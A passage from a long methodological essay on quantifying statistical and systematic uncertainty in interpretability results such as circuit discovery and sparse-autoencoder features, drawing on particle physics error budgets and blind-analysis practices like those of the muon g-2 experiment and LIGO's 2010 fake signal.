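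Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly well where the feature would be active. A single SAE therefore probably misses many features that a researcher would find meaningful.

In June 2026 Gerasimov and colleagues measured the stability of individual SAE features. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the seventh layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in a reference SAE, they recorded the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a similar one. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and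 required both directions to match.

The unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as words containing "cran", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to". Removing unstable features damaged the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Training on up to 10 billion tokens lowered the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off, so more data alone seems unlikely to eliminate unstable features.

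The region of activation space that the unstable features occupied recurred, even though the individual features did not. For example, three orthogonal features span a three-dimensional space, and another SAE can describe the same space with three different directions. If one of these directions makes the same angle with all three original features, its cosine with each is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. This is below the threshold for a match, so the feature appears to be new even though it lies in the same space.

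The region effectively covered about 60% of the dimensions of the activation space, so two random regions of that size would also overlap substantially. Better evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions. It worked nearly as well on the other SAEs, with an F1 score of about 0.7.

They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable across seeds, though many still received high description scores, as in the experiments of Heap and colleagues. Rerunning with new seeds revealed a failure that was not visible in those scores.

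Researchers can make SAEs more stable, but other properties usually get worse. An older type that penalises total activity had almost no unstable features in the GPT-2 experiments, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to SAEs for a small Pythia model. The share of live features common to different seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty also killed about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one case. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one than the rise in percentage.

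### Choosing a unit that is stable

In both the circuit and the SAE experiments, the same set of runs supports one claim and undermines another.

| Claim | What the researchers changed | How the claim fared |
|---|---|---|
| These particular connections form the copying circuit (Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters) | Input tokens | Average Jaccard index of 0.385 |
| The circuit found is enough to do most of the copying (same model) | Input tokens | Every circuit kept at least 80% of the full network's accuracy |
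| This direction is a feature (GPT-2) | SAE seed | About half of the features almost always recurred, and a tenth almost never did |
| The features that rarely recur lie in this region (GPT-2) | SAE seed | A classifier trained on one SAE carried over to others |

An uncertainty applies to a specific claim, not to a method. "Circuit discovery is unstable" is too broad, because the list of connections may vary while the circuit's function stays the same. Physicists make a similar choice when they have too few events for a fine histogram and merge neighbouring bins, which gives smaller uncertainties but less detail. Knowing which of several connections carries the signal may not matter to someone predicting when a model will copy a token, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to disable the copying by cutting one connection.

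### Reporting uncertainty on a structure

A single overlap figure doesn't show which parts of a circuit are uncertain. Suppose the circuits from a bootstrap have about 20 connections each and an average overlap index of 0.56. This could happen if 28 connections each appear in 72% of the resamples, or if nine appear in every resample and another 22 each appear in half of them. Both patterns give the same index, but only the second has a core of connections that a reader can rely on.

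The simplest way to distinguish them is to report an *inclusion frequency* for each connection *e*, the share of the *B* resamples whose circuit contains it:

s(*e*) = (number of circuits that contain *e*) / *B*

The published circuit then lists each connection with the fraction of resamples in which it appears. With 100 resamples, a frequency of 0.80 has a statistical uncertainty of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. With only three, a connection that appears every time could still have a true frequency as low as 0.29, at 95% confidence. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its circuit search on three sets of inputs and reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 in four models. Most papers offer less than this. Three runs are enough to reveal gross instability but too few to rank individual connections.

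*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) studied networks that classify images and searched for each circuit 20 times, using a different set of 128 images each time. It calls a connection stable if it appears in more than 90% of the runs, borderline if it appears in 50% to 90%, and unstable below that. About a third of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs, and those leading out of attention heads were the least stable. Overlap between runs rose steadily as the number of images increased from 8 to 128, as it should if statistical uncertainty shrinks with more data.

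The same count can be made across settings. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes one graph of a model's features using several combinations of thresholds. It then divides the connections into a core that survives every combination, contingent connections that survive at least half, and noise. With nine combinations, the average index between circuits was only about 0.33 for Gemma 2 and 0.35 for Llama 3.2. To check that the core mattered, Parekh patched its components with values from another prompt. This moved the output towards the other prompt's answer 57% as far as patching every component that survived any setting. Patching the same number of random components moved it 20% as far.

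If each setting is stricter than the last, the core is the same as the circuit from the strictest setting, and varying the settings adds nothing. Parekh avoids this by pairing strict thresholds for components with loose ones for connections, and vice versa. The frequencies still describe only the settings tried. Averaging them with frequencies from a bootstrap would mix a systematic uncertainty with a statistical one, so a paper should report the two in separate columns.

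Méloux and colleagues counted how often each connection appeared in 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, varying the data and several settings together. Of 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared at least once. The most common appeared in 92% of the circuits and the fiftieth most common in 49%, with no clear gap between them to mark the edge of a circuit. Researchers can also use such frequencies to build a better circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that appeared in most of their three draws, and accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points.

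A connection's inclusion frequency is not the probability that the connection is real, because a search that wrongly includes it on every resample gives it a frequency of 100%. To turn frequencies into probabilities, a researcher would have to calibrate them on networks with known circuits, as with search scores.

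## Drawing up the table of systematic uncertainties

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who published it in 2022, reported that its 26 attention heads recover 87% of the full network's preference for the right name. *Case Study*, an online audit of their work, points out that the figure has no confidence interval, so it could be good to within 2% or only to within 15%. A bootstrap over prompts would supply the statistical part of that interval. The systematic part comes from choices that the researchers made once and then kept, and estimating it takes five steps:

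1. List everything about the method that could have shifted the result.
2. Estimate how far each item shifts it, usually by changing that item and rerunning the analysis.
3. Decide which shifts have a common cause.
4. Add the shifts that have a common cause, then combine everything in quadrature.
5. Report the total beside the statistical uncertainty, together with the table.

### Finding the sources

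There is no formula for listing systematic uncertainties. Seryakov calls evaluating them "an art" because it depends on how well researchers know their own experiment. Researchers can easily leave out an instrument that everyone trusts, such as a ruler. When Seryakov taught experimental physics, he bought two shop rulers whose centimetres had different lengths.

Seryakov ran into the same problem when he tested whether an opponent's name affects how Llama 3.1 8B plays poker. The prompt gave the model a weak hand and told it nothing about the opponent except the name. He ran it 400 times for each name and 1,000 times with no name, and recorded how often the model raised. With one male and one female name, he found a significant difference and concluded that the model was sexist. With ten names, he found that the bias depended on the particular name: the model played more aggressively against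 Charlotte and much less aggressively against Emma. He then raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, from 0.7 to 1. He had expected more scatter, but the bias moved to different names and sometimes changed direction.

The experiment is informal and concerns a model's behaviour rather than its internals. Some of the change between temperatures may also be noise, because testing ten names at two temperatures gives 20 chances of a false positive. The first reversal is more instructive, because comparing two names can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of the names themselves, however many times the model plays.

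According to Seryakov, researchers can either vary each setting that matters and add the resulting change to the uncertainty, or restrict their conclusion to the setting used. He expects this work to make a study take ten times as long.

### Estimating a shift

Some sources of uncertainty appear in the formula for the result, as the detector's efficiency did in the gamma-ray example, so their effect on it can be calculated algebraically. Others are numbers inside a simulation or a program. For these, Barlow recommends rerunning the analysis with the number set one standard uncertainty above its best value and then one below. Half the difference between the two results goes into the table.

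Most choices in interpretability have no such scale, because nothing lies one standard uncertainty away from "replace the activation with zeros". Barlow offers rules of thumb for discrete choices, where *d* is the difference between two results:

| Situation | Value to quote | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One preferred method and one alternative | Result of the preferred method | *d* |
| Two equally good methods | Average of the two | *d*/√2 |
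| Several equally good methods | Average of all | Their standard deviation |
| Two extremes, with the truth anywhere between | Midpoint | *d*/√12 |

The third rule applies to results in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). When a researcher disables an attention head, other heads sometimes take over its work. One way to find these backups in GPT-2 small is to remove each head on its own and rank the heads by the effect. The paper scores a ranking by the chance that it places a true backup above another head, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.603 when zeros replaced a head's output, 0.753 with average values, 0.691 with values from random prompts and 0.699 with random noise. Barlow's rule gives 0.69 ± 0.06, whereas the uncertainty from changing the prompts was at most 0.02. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for the effects of removing heads together, made this systematic uncertainty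 much smaller, with scores between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four replacements.

An estimated shift has its own uncertainty, which is larger if the researcher reruns the analysis on only a few prompts. Barlow advises against adding this uncertainty to the total. If it is small, adding it makes no difference, and if it is large, the researcher should run more prompts.

### Evaluating an effect or checking for a mistake

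Barlow insists on separating two reasons for changing a setting and looking at the result. In an *evaluation*, the researcher knows that an effect exists and wants to measure its size. In a *check*, the researcher looks for mistakes by changing something that should make no difference, such as the graphics card that runs the analysis. Barlow suggests asking whether you expect an effect and whether you know how much to vary the setting. Answering yes to both indicates an evaluation.

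Evaluations go into the table. If a check passes, Barlow advises ticking a box and adding nothing. Many physicists add the small difference anyway and call the result conservative. He objects that this is illogical, since they have just decided that there is no effect, and that it penalises diligence. Suppose a careful researcher runs 25 checks, each changing the result by a harmless 0.01. Adding these changes in quadrature gives √25 × 0.01 = 0.05, while a careless colleague who ran one check would report 0.01.

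To decide whether a check has passed, the researcher needs to know how large a difference to expect. A common check repeats the analysis on a subset of the data. The two results share data, so they should agree better than two independent measurements would. If the full sample has uncertainty σ₁ and the subset σ₂, Barlow shows that the typical difference is

σ(difference) = √(σ₂² − σ₁²)

Suppose a circuit scores 0.82 ± 0.02 on 1,000 prompts, of which 250 happen to be set in a shop. The location shouldn't matter. The uncertainty on those 250 prompts is twice as large, 0.04, so the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is √(0.04² − 0.02²) ≈ 0.035. A score of 0.78 on the shop prompts would pass the check. A score of 0.70 would be 3.5 standard deviations away, and the researcher should look for the reason. With 20 such checks, one difference of about two standard deviations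 is normal.

When a check fails, widening the uncertainty to cover the discrepancy seldom works. Barlow shows why with a detector whose true response is *y* = *x* + 0.3*x*². A physicist calibrates it for *x* between 0 and 1 and fits a straight line with a slope of 1.3. Fitting each half of the range separately as a check gives slopes of 1.15 and 1.45. The physicist should find the curve that explains the difference, but misses it and quotes the slope as 1.3 ± 0.15. Between 0 and 1 this uncertainty is too large, because the original line is never wrong by more than 0.05. At *x* = 5 it is far too small, because the line gives 6.45, the extra uncertainty allows for an error of 0.75, and the true value is 12.5.

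### Type of ablation

Researchers usually score a circuit by *ablating* everything outside it, which means overwriting the activations in the rest of the network to remove their contribution. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated in the same way.

They then took the Mary-and-John circuit and changed only the scoring. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads by substituting average values, except at the token positions where those heads are part of the circuit. Ablating individual connections instead raised the score. Using values from single altered prompts instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating at every position. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full network's did, and others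 scored below 0%, meaning it favored the wrong name. The version that best matched the original description of the circuit had a median well above 100%.

Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models and removed them by substituting either zeros or average values. To score a circuit, they took the accuracy lost by removing it, subtracted the accuracy lost by removing a random set of the same size, and divided the difference by the full model's accuracy.

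| Circuit made of | Search method | Score with zeros | Score with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and layers of neurons | Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and layers of neurons | Relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Single neurons | Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Single neurons | Relevance patching | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The choice between zeros and averages changes these scores by at most 0.05. One reason may be that each score is a difference, so damage that zeros do to any set of components appears in both terms and largely cancels, like the radius error in Barlow's cylinder. The figures are also averages over many tasks and models, which can hide large shifts in single cases.

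*Circuit Condensation* (2026) scores its circuits for naming the next variable in code documentation with values from altered prompts. With average values instead, the scores were 0.00 for Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, but still 0.92 for Llama 3.2 1B. A researcher therefore has to measure this entry for each circuit rather than copy it from someone else's table.

Choosing the ablation with the best score is no solution either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get by ablating with values from other inputs than with averages, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying.

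A related choice is how much of the circuit to keep. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of their copying circuits by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the selected connections. If a claim is about particular connections, keeping the rejected ones is a mistake to correct rather than an uncertainty to list in the table.

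### Output metric

Zhang and Nanda measured where GPT-2 XL processes facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They divided the total effect of restoring activations at the last token of the subject by the total effect at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping the subject, the ratio was 4.33 for the probability of the right answer and 1.22 for the difference between the raw scores of the right and wrong answers. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two metrics disagreed about which tokens mattered more.

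Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that harm performance. On Zhang and Nanda's altered Mary-and-John prompts, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. They counted a harmful head as detected only if its effect was below −0.027. One head known to be harmful scored −0.022 and was missed, although it was detected using the difference in raw scores, which Zhang and Nanda recommend for most purposes. Researchers who know of such a defect should switch metrics and use the table only for the uncertainty that remains over which reasonable metric to choose.

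Even the order of the arithmetic can change the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the raw-score differences over all prompts before calculating a percentage. Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, which gave a substantially higher figure. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

### Prompt template

If John is the name repeated later, the Mary-and-John circuit scores higher when the sentence opens with "When John and Mary went to the shop" than with "When Mary and John went to the shop". Larger changes in wording have larger effects. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. They counted a failure only if the loss exceeded the bootstrap noise. Of 136 pairs across three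 models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

In one of the tasks, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then names the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Changing the prompt can even reverse a circuit's effect. Wu and colleagues describe a circuit chosen to make plural verbs more likely on one prompt that made singular verbs more likely on another.

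A shift of 0.66 can hardly be treated as the uncertainty on a single number. As with Barlow's curved detector, the pattern is more informative than a wider error bar. Here the overlap between circuits fell steadily as the positions moved further apart, so the claim should state which positions it applies to.

### Gradient approximation

Integrated gradients and relevance patching both estimate patching effects from slopes, but relevance patching changes the rules for calculating the slope so that a component's importance passes from layer to layer without loss. Li and Subramani used each method to select the top 10% of heads and layers of neurons for each prompt, then kept those selected in at least half of the prompts. The circuits from the two methods for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. Circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped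 more, with an index of 0.56.

In the table above, the choice of search method changes the score by 0.45 for circuits of heads and layers, about fifteen times as much as the choice of ablation, but it hardly changes the score for single neurons. These are differences between two whole circuits, so only calibration against exact patching would show which approximation is more accurate.

### What a replacement model fails to reconstruct

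Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model arrives at its output on a single prompt. The method replaces the model's layers of neurons with a *transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates what those layers compute using a small number of active features. The graph shows how these features influence one another and the output.

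The imitation of the original model is imperfect, so researchers add the missing part back as *error nodes*, whose contents nobody can interpret. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected model behaves exactly like the original, but only on the given input, because the corrections come from that input.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on these nodes. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from readable nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through any error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs, and the best has a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617. About 38% of the influence therefore passes through at least one error node. The replacement score is lower because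 a longer path is more likely to include an error node. If 90% of the influence at each step came from readable nodes, only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% would pass through five steps without reaching an error node.

Sparse autoencoders leave similar gaps. On Li and Subramani's prompts, published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B failed to reconstruct 6% of the variation in activations at the first layer and 53% at a late layer.

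The part that the features miss, the reconstruction error, also changes when researchers intervene. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests how well feature values can reproduce the effect of an intervention. When the test used the exact new values of all the later features but kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, the mean error in reproducing the effect was 0.269. The mismatch disappeared when the test used the reconstruction error from the new run, so exact feature values alone were not enough to reproduce the effect.

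The 38% is hard to convert into a ± because it might carry more of the same computation or something entirely different. It is better to report it on its own line than to add it in quadrature. Researchers can avoid the problem by building graphs from all of the model's own neurons, which leaves nothing out. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the full set a replacement score of 1.0, but a graph with that many nodes is much harder to read.

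### Labels written by a language model

*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for building attribution graphs, reports that researchers often have a language model describe transcoder features, as they do for autoencoders. Some also let a model decide which features to keep. To study distress in Gemma 3 27B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses Claude Haiku to select the neurons for apology and distress. Another judge might have selected different neurons, which would change the graph.

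Published error rates for such labels are scarce, but a researcher can estimate one. Suppose a graph has 50 labelled features, and a second language model and a person relabel all of them from the same example texts. If six labels change in meaning, 12% are in doubt, and the researcher can redraw the graph without those features to see whether the conclusion holds. Asking the same model again is less useful, because it may repeat its mistakes. High scores for the labels are also not enough to establish that they are correct, as the null tests of autoencoders showed.

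### A worked budget

The following numbers are invented. A circuit of attention heads recovers 0.82 of a behaviour, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.02 from a bootstrap over prompts. The researcher has a preferred option for each of four choices. She reruns the analysis with one alternative at a time and takes the full difference from the original result as the uncertainty for that choice. The circuit involves no autoencoder or written labels, so those sources of uncertainty don't apply.

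| Source | Preferred option | Alternative | Result with the alternative | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Values from altered prompts | Average values | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Template | Original wording | Second wording | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Metric | Difference in raw scores | Probability | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Approximation | Integrated gradients | Exact patching | 0.84 | 0.02 |

If the shifts are independent, the systematic total is

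√(0.07² + 0.04² + 0.03² + 0.02²) = √0.0078 ≈ 0.088

and the researcher reports 0.82 ± 0.02 (statistical) ± 0.09 (systematic).

The template and the metric may not be independent. Suppose both shifts depend on how confident the network is in its answers. A single unknown then drives both, and they move together. The researcher adds them before squaring:

√(0.07² + (0.04 + 0.03)² + 0.02²) = √0.0102 ≈ 0.101

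The table also shows where more work would help. A hundred times as many prompts would cut the statistical uncertainty to 0.002 but lower the overall uncertainty only from 0.091 to 0.088. Replacing the gradient approximation with exact patching would lower the systematic total to 0.086. Settling the question of ablation would lower that total to 0.054.

Changing one item at a time assumes that the shifts add up. The researcher can test this by making all four changes at once, which should give 0.82 − 0.07 − 0.04 − 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.70. If the result is 0.40, the choices interact and the table is unreliable. Miller and colleagues found their extreme scores by trying combinations of changes.

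Keeping the statistical and systematic uncertainties separate matters most when comparing circuits. Suppose a second circuit scores 0.74 ± 0.02 on different prompts, with the same four choices. If those choices shift both scores equally, the systematic part cancels and the difference is 0.08 ± 0.03. Otherwise, some or all of the difference may come from the choices. The researcher has to rerun both circuits with each alternative to check whether the shifts are equal.

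### No agreed range

A physicist who varies a magnetic field by one standard uncertainty knows the size of that step from a separate measurement. Nobody has measured how far apart two kinds of ablation are, and Barlow's rules of thumb for turning the difference between two results into an uncertainty give different answers for the same pair. Scores of 0.82 and 0.75 become 0.82 ± 0.07 if the first is preferred, 0.785 ± 0.05 if the two are treated as equals, and 0.785 ± 0.02 if they are treated as extremes. Barlow calls these rules ballpark estimates and warns against relying on them too heavily. A researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the scores can choose the one that gives the smallest uncertainty.

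Physicists also have to guess some uncertainties. When theorists calculate a quantity by adding ever smaller terms and stop after the third, they have to guess the size of what they left out, because repeating the calculation gives the same answer every time and leaves no spread to measure. Barlow accepts such guesses when they make up a small part of the total, as they usually do in physics. In the worked budget, however, the ablation line accounts for 63% of the systematic total once the entries are squared. A field-wide list of standard replacement values, such as zeros, averages and values from altered prompts, would make different papers' guesses comparable, even if it could not show that the range was right.

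### Choices that change the question

As with the choice of replacement prompts, some alternatives measure a different quantity, so the difference between their results is not an error. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the compiled network that calculates the fraction of x's. One connection carries the positions of the tokens to the network's attention head. Those positions are the same for every input, so the connection seems irrelevant when a researcher replaces its value with one from another prompt, but essential when the researcher uses zeros. Three search methods appeared to fail on this network because they used values from other prompts, while the answer key was based on zeros. Once the methods and the answer key used the same kind of replacement, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

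Whether ablation belongs in the table therefore depends on the claim. The table needs no ablation line for the claim "These heads recover 82% of the behaviour when values from altered prompts replace everything else", and the systematic total in the worked budget falls to 0.054. It does need one for "These heads perform the task", which should hold under any reasonable ablation. Researchers can narrow a claim to reduce its uncertainty, but they should not report the smaller uncertainty and then state the broader claim in the abstract.

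### Sources missing from the list

The total of 0.088 covers only the four sources that the researcher thought of, and it is easy to miss one. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with the questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on arithmetic, the same as a circuit found on arithmetic alone, and 0.70 on the boxes, where a dedicated circuit scored 0.60. The arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. A researcher could not have learned from the mixed circuit's scores that it combined them. Someone who assumed a single mechanism could vary the ablation, the metric and the approximation, and still publish a small uncertainty on a misleading description.

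A failed check can reveal a source that nobody had listed. It also helps to publish the sources that the researcher considered but did not estimate, with a blank in the last column. In the worked budget, one such line might be "other languages: not tested". A blank adds nothing to the total, but other people can use it to decide what to try first when they repeat the measurement. Physicists discovered by repeating measurements that many of their published uncertainties were too small.

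## Hiding the answer until the analysis is fixed

A physicist's error budget has no entry for the effect of wanting a particular answer. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman define *experimenter's bias* as the unintended pull of a result towards earlier measurements, theory or some other expectation. They argue that nobody can estimate its size, so researchers have to prevent it through blind analysis.

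### How an honest analysis drifts

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how the bias usually arises. A physicist compares a new result with theory and with other experiments. If they disagree, the physicist looks for a bug, usually finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. Each fix may be correct, but stopping when the answer looks right biases the result.

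Suppose the true value is 100, the accepted value is 103, and an analysis contains two mistakes, one that adds 3 and one that subtracts 5. The first result is 98. The physicist finds the second mistake, corrects it, gets 103 and publishes without finding the first mistake. Klein and Roodman call this *stopping bias* and think it is probably the most common kind of bias in their field.

The choice of which data to keep can also bias a result. Klein and Roodman imagine a search that starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of them. If the physicist watches the result while adjusting the rules, and each rule keeps 1% more than it should, the excess looks like a signal of about three standard deviations. In the 1960s, one group reported that the peak of a particle called the A2 was split in two, and theorists tried to explain why. According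 to the lecture slides *Blind Analyses*, the group discarded whole runs in which the split did not appear, and the detector was so complex that they could always find another reason to reject a run.

Evidence that the bias is widespread is weaker. Klein and Roodman collected the published history of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They divided each measurement's distance from a reference value by the measurement's uncertainty, squared the result and added up the squares. If the measurements scatter as their uncertainties predict, the total should be about 83. It was 131 when the reference was the average published before each measurement, and 250 when it was the modern average. So the measurements were closer to what physicists already believed than to the better value found later. Klein and Roodman point out that they selected the four histories themselves, and that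 a flaw shared by many experiments would produce the same pattern.

### Three ways to hide an answer

A secret offset suits a measurement that produces a single number. The KTeV experiment, which measured a tiny asymmetry in the decays of particles called kaons, had its software report

hidden result = (+1 or −1) × true result + *C*

where a random number generator chose the sign and the constant *C* without showing them to anyone. The physicists could still see how far the result moved when they changed a setting, so they could estimate its uncertainty. They could not see whether it was moving towards the value they expected. KTeV had to reveal the sign early to finish its systematic uncertainties, but it kept *C* secret until a week before announcing the result.

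An offset is harder to hide when other readings would expose it. Ayres, Ban and colleagues (2019), in *Data blinding for the nEDM experiment at PSI*, describe a search for a slight separation of electric charge inside the neutron. A false frequency would have contradicted the readings of 16 magnetometers, so the physicists instead altered the recorded spin of a few neutrons in each measurement cycle. Changing an average of about 3.4 out of 15,000 imitates a signal of a chosen size. They stored the original data separately so that a flaw in the blinding could not damage the experiment.

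Searches for rare events use a closed signal region. An experiment at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, looked for kaons that decay into a muon and an electron, which standard theory did not predict. Any such decays would fall within a small area of a graph of mass against sideways momentum. The method has three steps:

1. Hide all events in a box slightly larger than that area.
2. Use the events outside the box to set the selection rules and predict how many background events are inside it.
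3. Fix the rules, open the box and count.

The box contained no events, so the physicists published an upper limit on how often the decay happens. If they had been able to see inside from the start, they could have tightened a rule to remove an awkward event or loosened one to include it.

The third technique is to add fake signals. If the result is a count, a few people can mix an unknown number of fake events into the data and remove them once the analysis is finished. The other physicists can then study every event without knowing the true total.

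Researchers sometimes discover a problem only after they reveal the answer. Lyons (2016), in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, gives the unwritten rule that they should then change nothing unless people would think them stupid not to. His example is a search for dark matter in which every candidate occurs at midnight on the same weekend of the month. Klein and Roodman likewise see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong, and they accept corrections if the researchers report which changes they made afterward.

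### How the muon physicists did it

The muon experiment used two layers of secret offsets. One was in the clock that timed each positron, which nominally ticked 40 million times a second. According to Aguillard and colleagues, the real rate was somewhere between 39.997 and 39.999 million, so every frequency the physicists calculated was too high by an unknown amount between 25 and 75 parts per million (ppm). The earlier disagreement with theory was only 2.4 ppm, so nobody could tell whether the new result confirmed it.

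Girotti (2022) reports in *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* that only two people outside the collaboration knew the clock's true rate. The clock was kept in a locked crate, and *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) adds that Fermilab scientists from outside the collaboration checked it every week.

Five teams analysed the muons' spin frequency in the data from 2021 to 2023, and each had its own software offset. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains how this worked for the first dataset. Each team chose a phrase, and a program converted it into a random offset of up to about 24 ppm in either direction. The same phrase always gave the same offset, so a team could repeat its analysis without learning the number. The teams' results differed by unknown amounts, so they could not adjust their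 work to match one another.

Once each team had finished its analysis and estimated its systematic uncertainties, the teams switched to a common offset. Any differences between their results were then real, and the teams could investigate them while the true value was still hidden. For the first dataset, the collaboration removed the common offset and revealed the clock's rate only after deciding to publish.

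These precautions stopped the physicists from choosing a correction that made the old and new results agree. They did not prevent the sign error in the 2019 and 2020 results, because blinding removes only one reason for overlooking mistakes.

### A fake discovery

In 2010, the American observatory LIGO and its European partner Virgo used a fake signal to test their whole collaboration. No one had yet detected a gravitational wave directly. The scientists had agreed that a small team could secretly add simulated signals to the detectors, or none at all. Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, by two of the scientists involved, puts the team at about five people. The team made the fake signals by nudging the detectors' suspended masses with a magnetic field. This left traces in some data channels, which everyone else promised not to look at.

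On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded a strong fake signal, like that of two merging stars or black holes. The scientists, who did not know it was fake, alerted telescopes, searched for faults and calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They spent six months on the analysis and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, with about 300 people in the room and another 100 on video, they voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. The director of the LIGO laboratory then opened an envelope and told them the signal was fake.

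The search had found the signal but misjudged its source. LIGO attributed the error to two bugs in the software that created the fake signal. An outdated model made a neutron star and a black hole look like two black holes, and a sign error put the source in the wrong part of the sky. Once the scientists allowed for these bugs, their analysis recovered the right values.

The fake signal forced hundreds of people to agree on how much evidence was enough before their reputations depended on the answer, though a single test gives little information about the collaboration's success rate. According to Nautilus, people who doubted that the detectors were sensitive enough had to take the signal seriously, and people who badly wanted a discovery had to consider that it might be fake. When a real gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, the scientists reused the checklist from 2010.

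### The case against blinding

One objection is that there is little direct evidence for the bias. Klein and Roodman concede that they cannot say conclusively whether the bias has influenced measurements in their field. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who want other sciences to adopt blinding, say that researchers should test whether it works rather than assume it does. Lyons offers an anecdote in favour of blinding. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis to a group that claimed to have found free quarks, and the group published no further results on them.

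Hiding the result also hides clues to systematic errors, since a strange answer is often the first sign of a fault. Bernauer, Cline and colleagues (2023), in *Blinding for precision scattering experiments*, accept this risk. If physicists find a fault only after the reveal, they have to correct it with the answer in view, which is what blinding was meant to prevent. Bernauer and colleagues' experiment scatters several kinds of particle off protons, and they plan to reveal the least controversial data first so that they can fix any faults in those data while the rest remain hidden.

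Blinding can also delay a discovery. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose group was searching for a rare pion decay and concentrated on reducing the background. The signal turned out to be about a hundred times stronger than an earlier limit had allowed, and the group could have seen it on the first day. Klein and Roodman reply that looking at a small part of the data would have revealed it. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) adds that physicists must leave that part out of the final result to call the analysis fully blind.

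*A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (Chekanov, 2021) argues against using blinding in searches for unknown particles. In some of these searches, theory predicts the background only to within a few per cent, while the data can reveal bumps of a few parts per thousand. Physicists will therefore see unexplained features when they unblind the data, and will have to investigate them with the data in view. Chekanov also argues that blind searches have produced no unexpected discovery beyond standard theory in recent decades, whereas physicists found the gluon and the top quark without strict blinding. That history is weak evidence, because there may have been nothing to find, and Chekanov admits that the false discoveries prevented by blinding are hard to count.

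The objections are weakest when researchers know in advance which number they want to measure, because an offset then leaves almost all of their checks intact. Interpretability researchers often don't yet know what they are looking for, which is when the objections are strongest.

### Designs for interpretability

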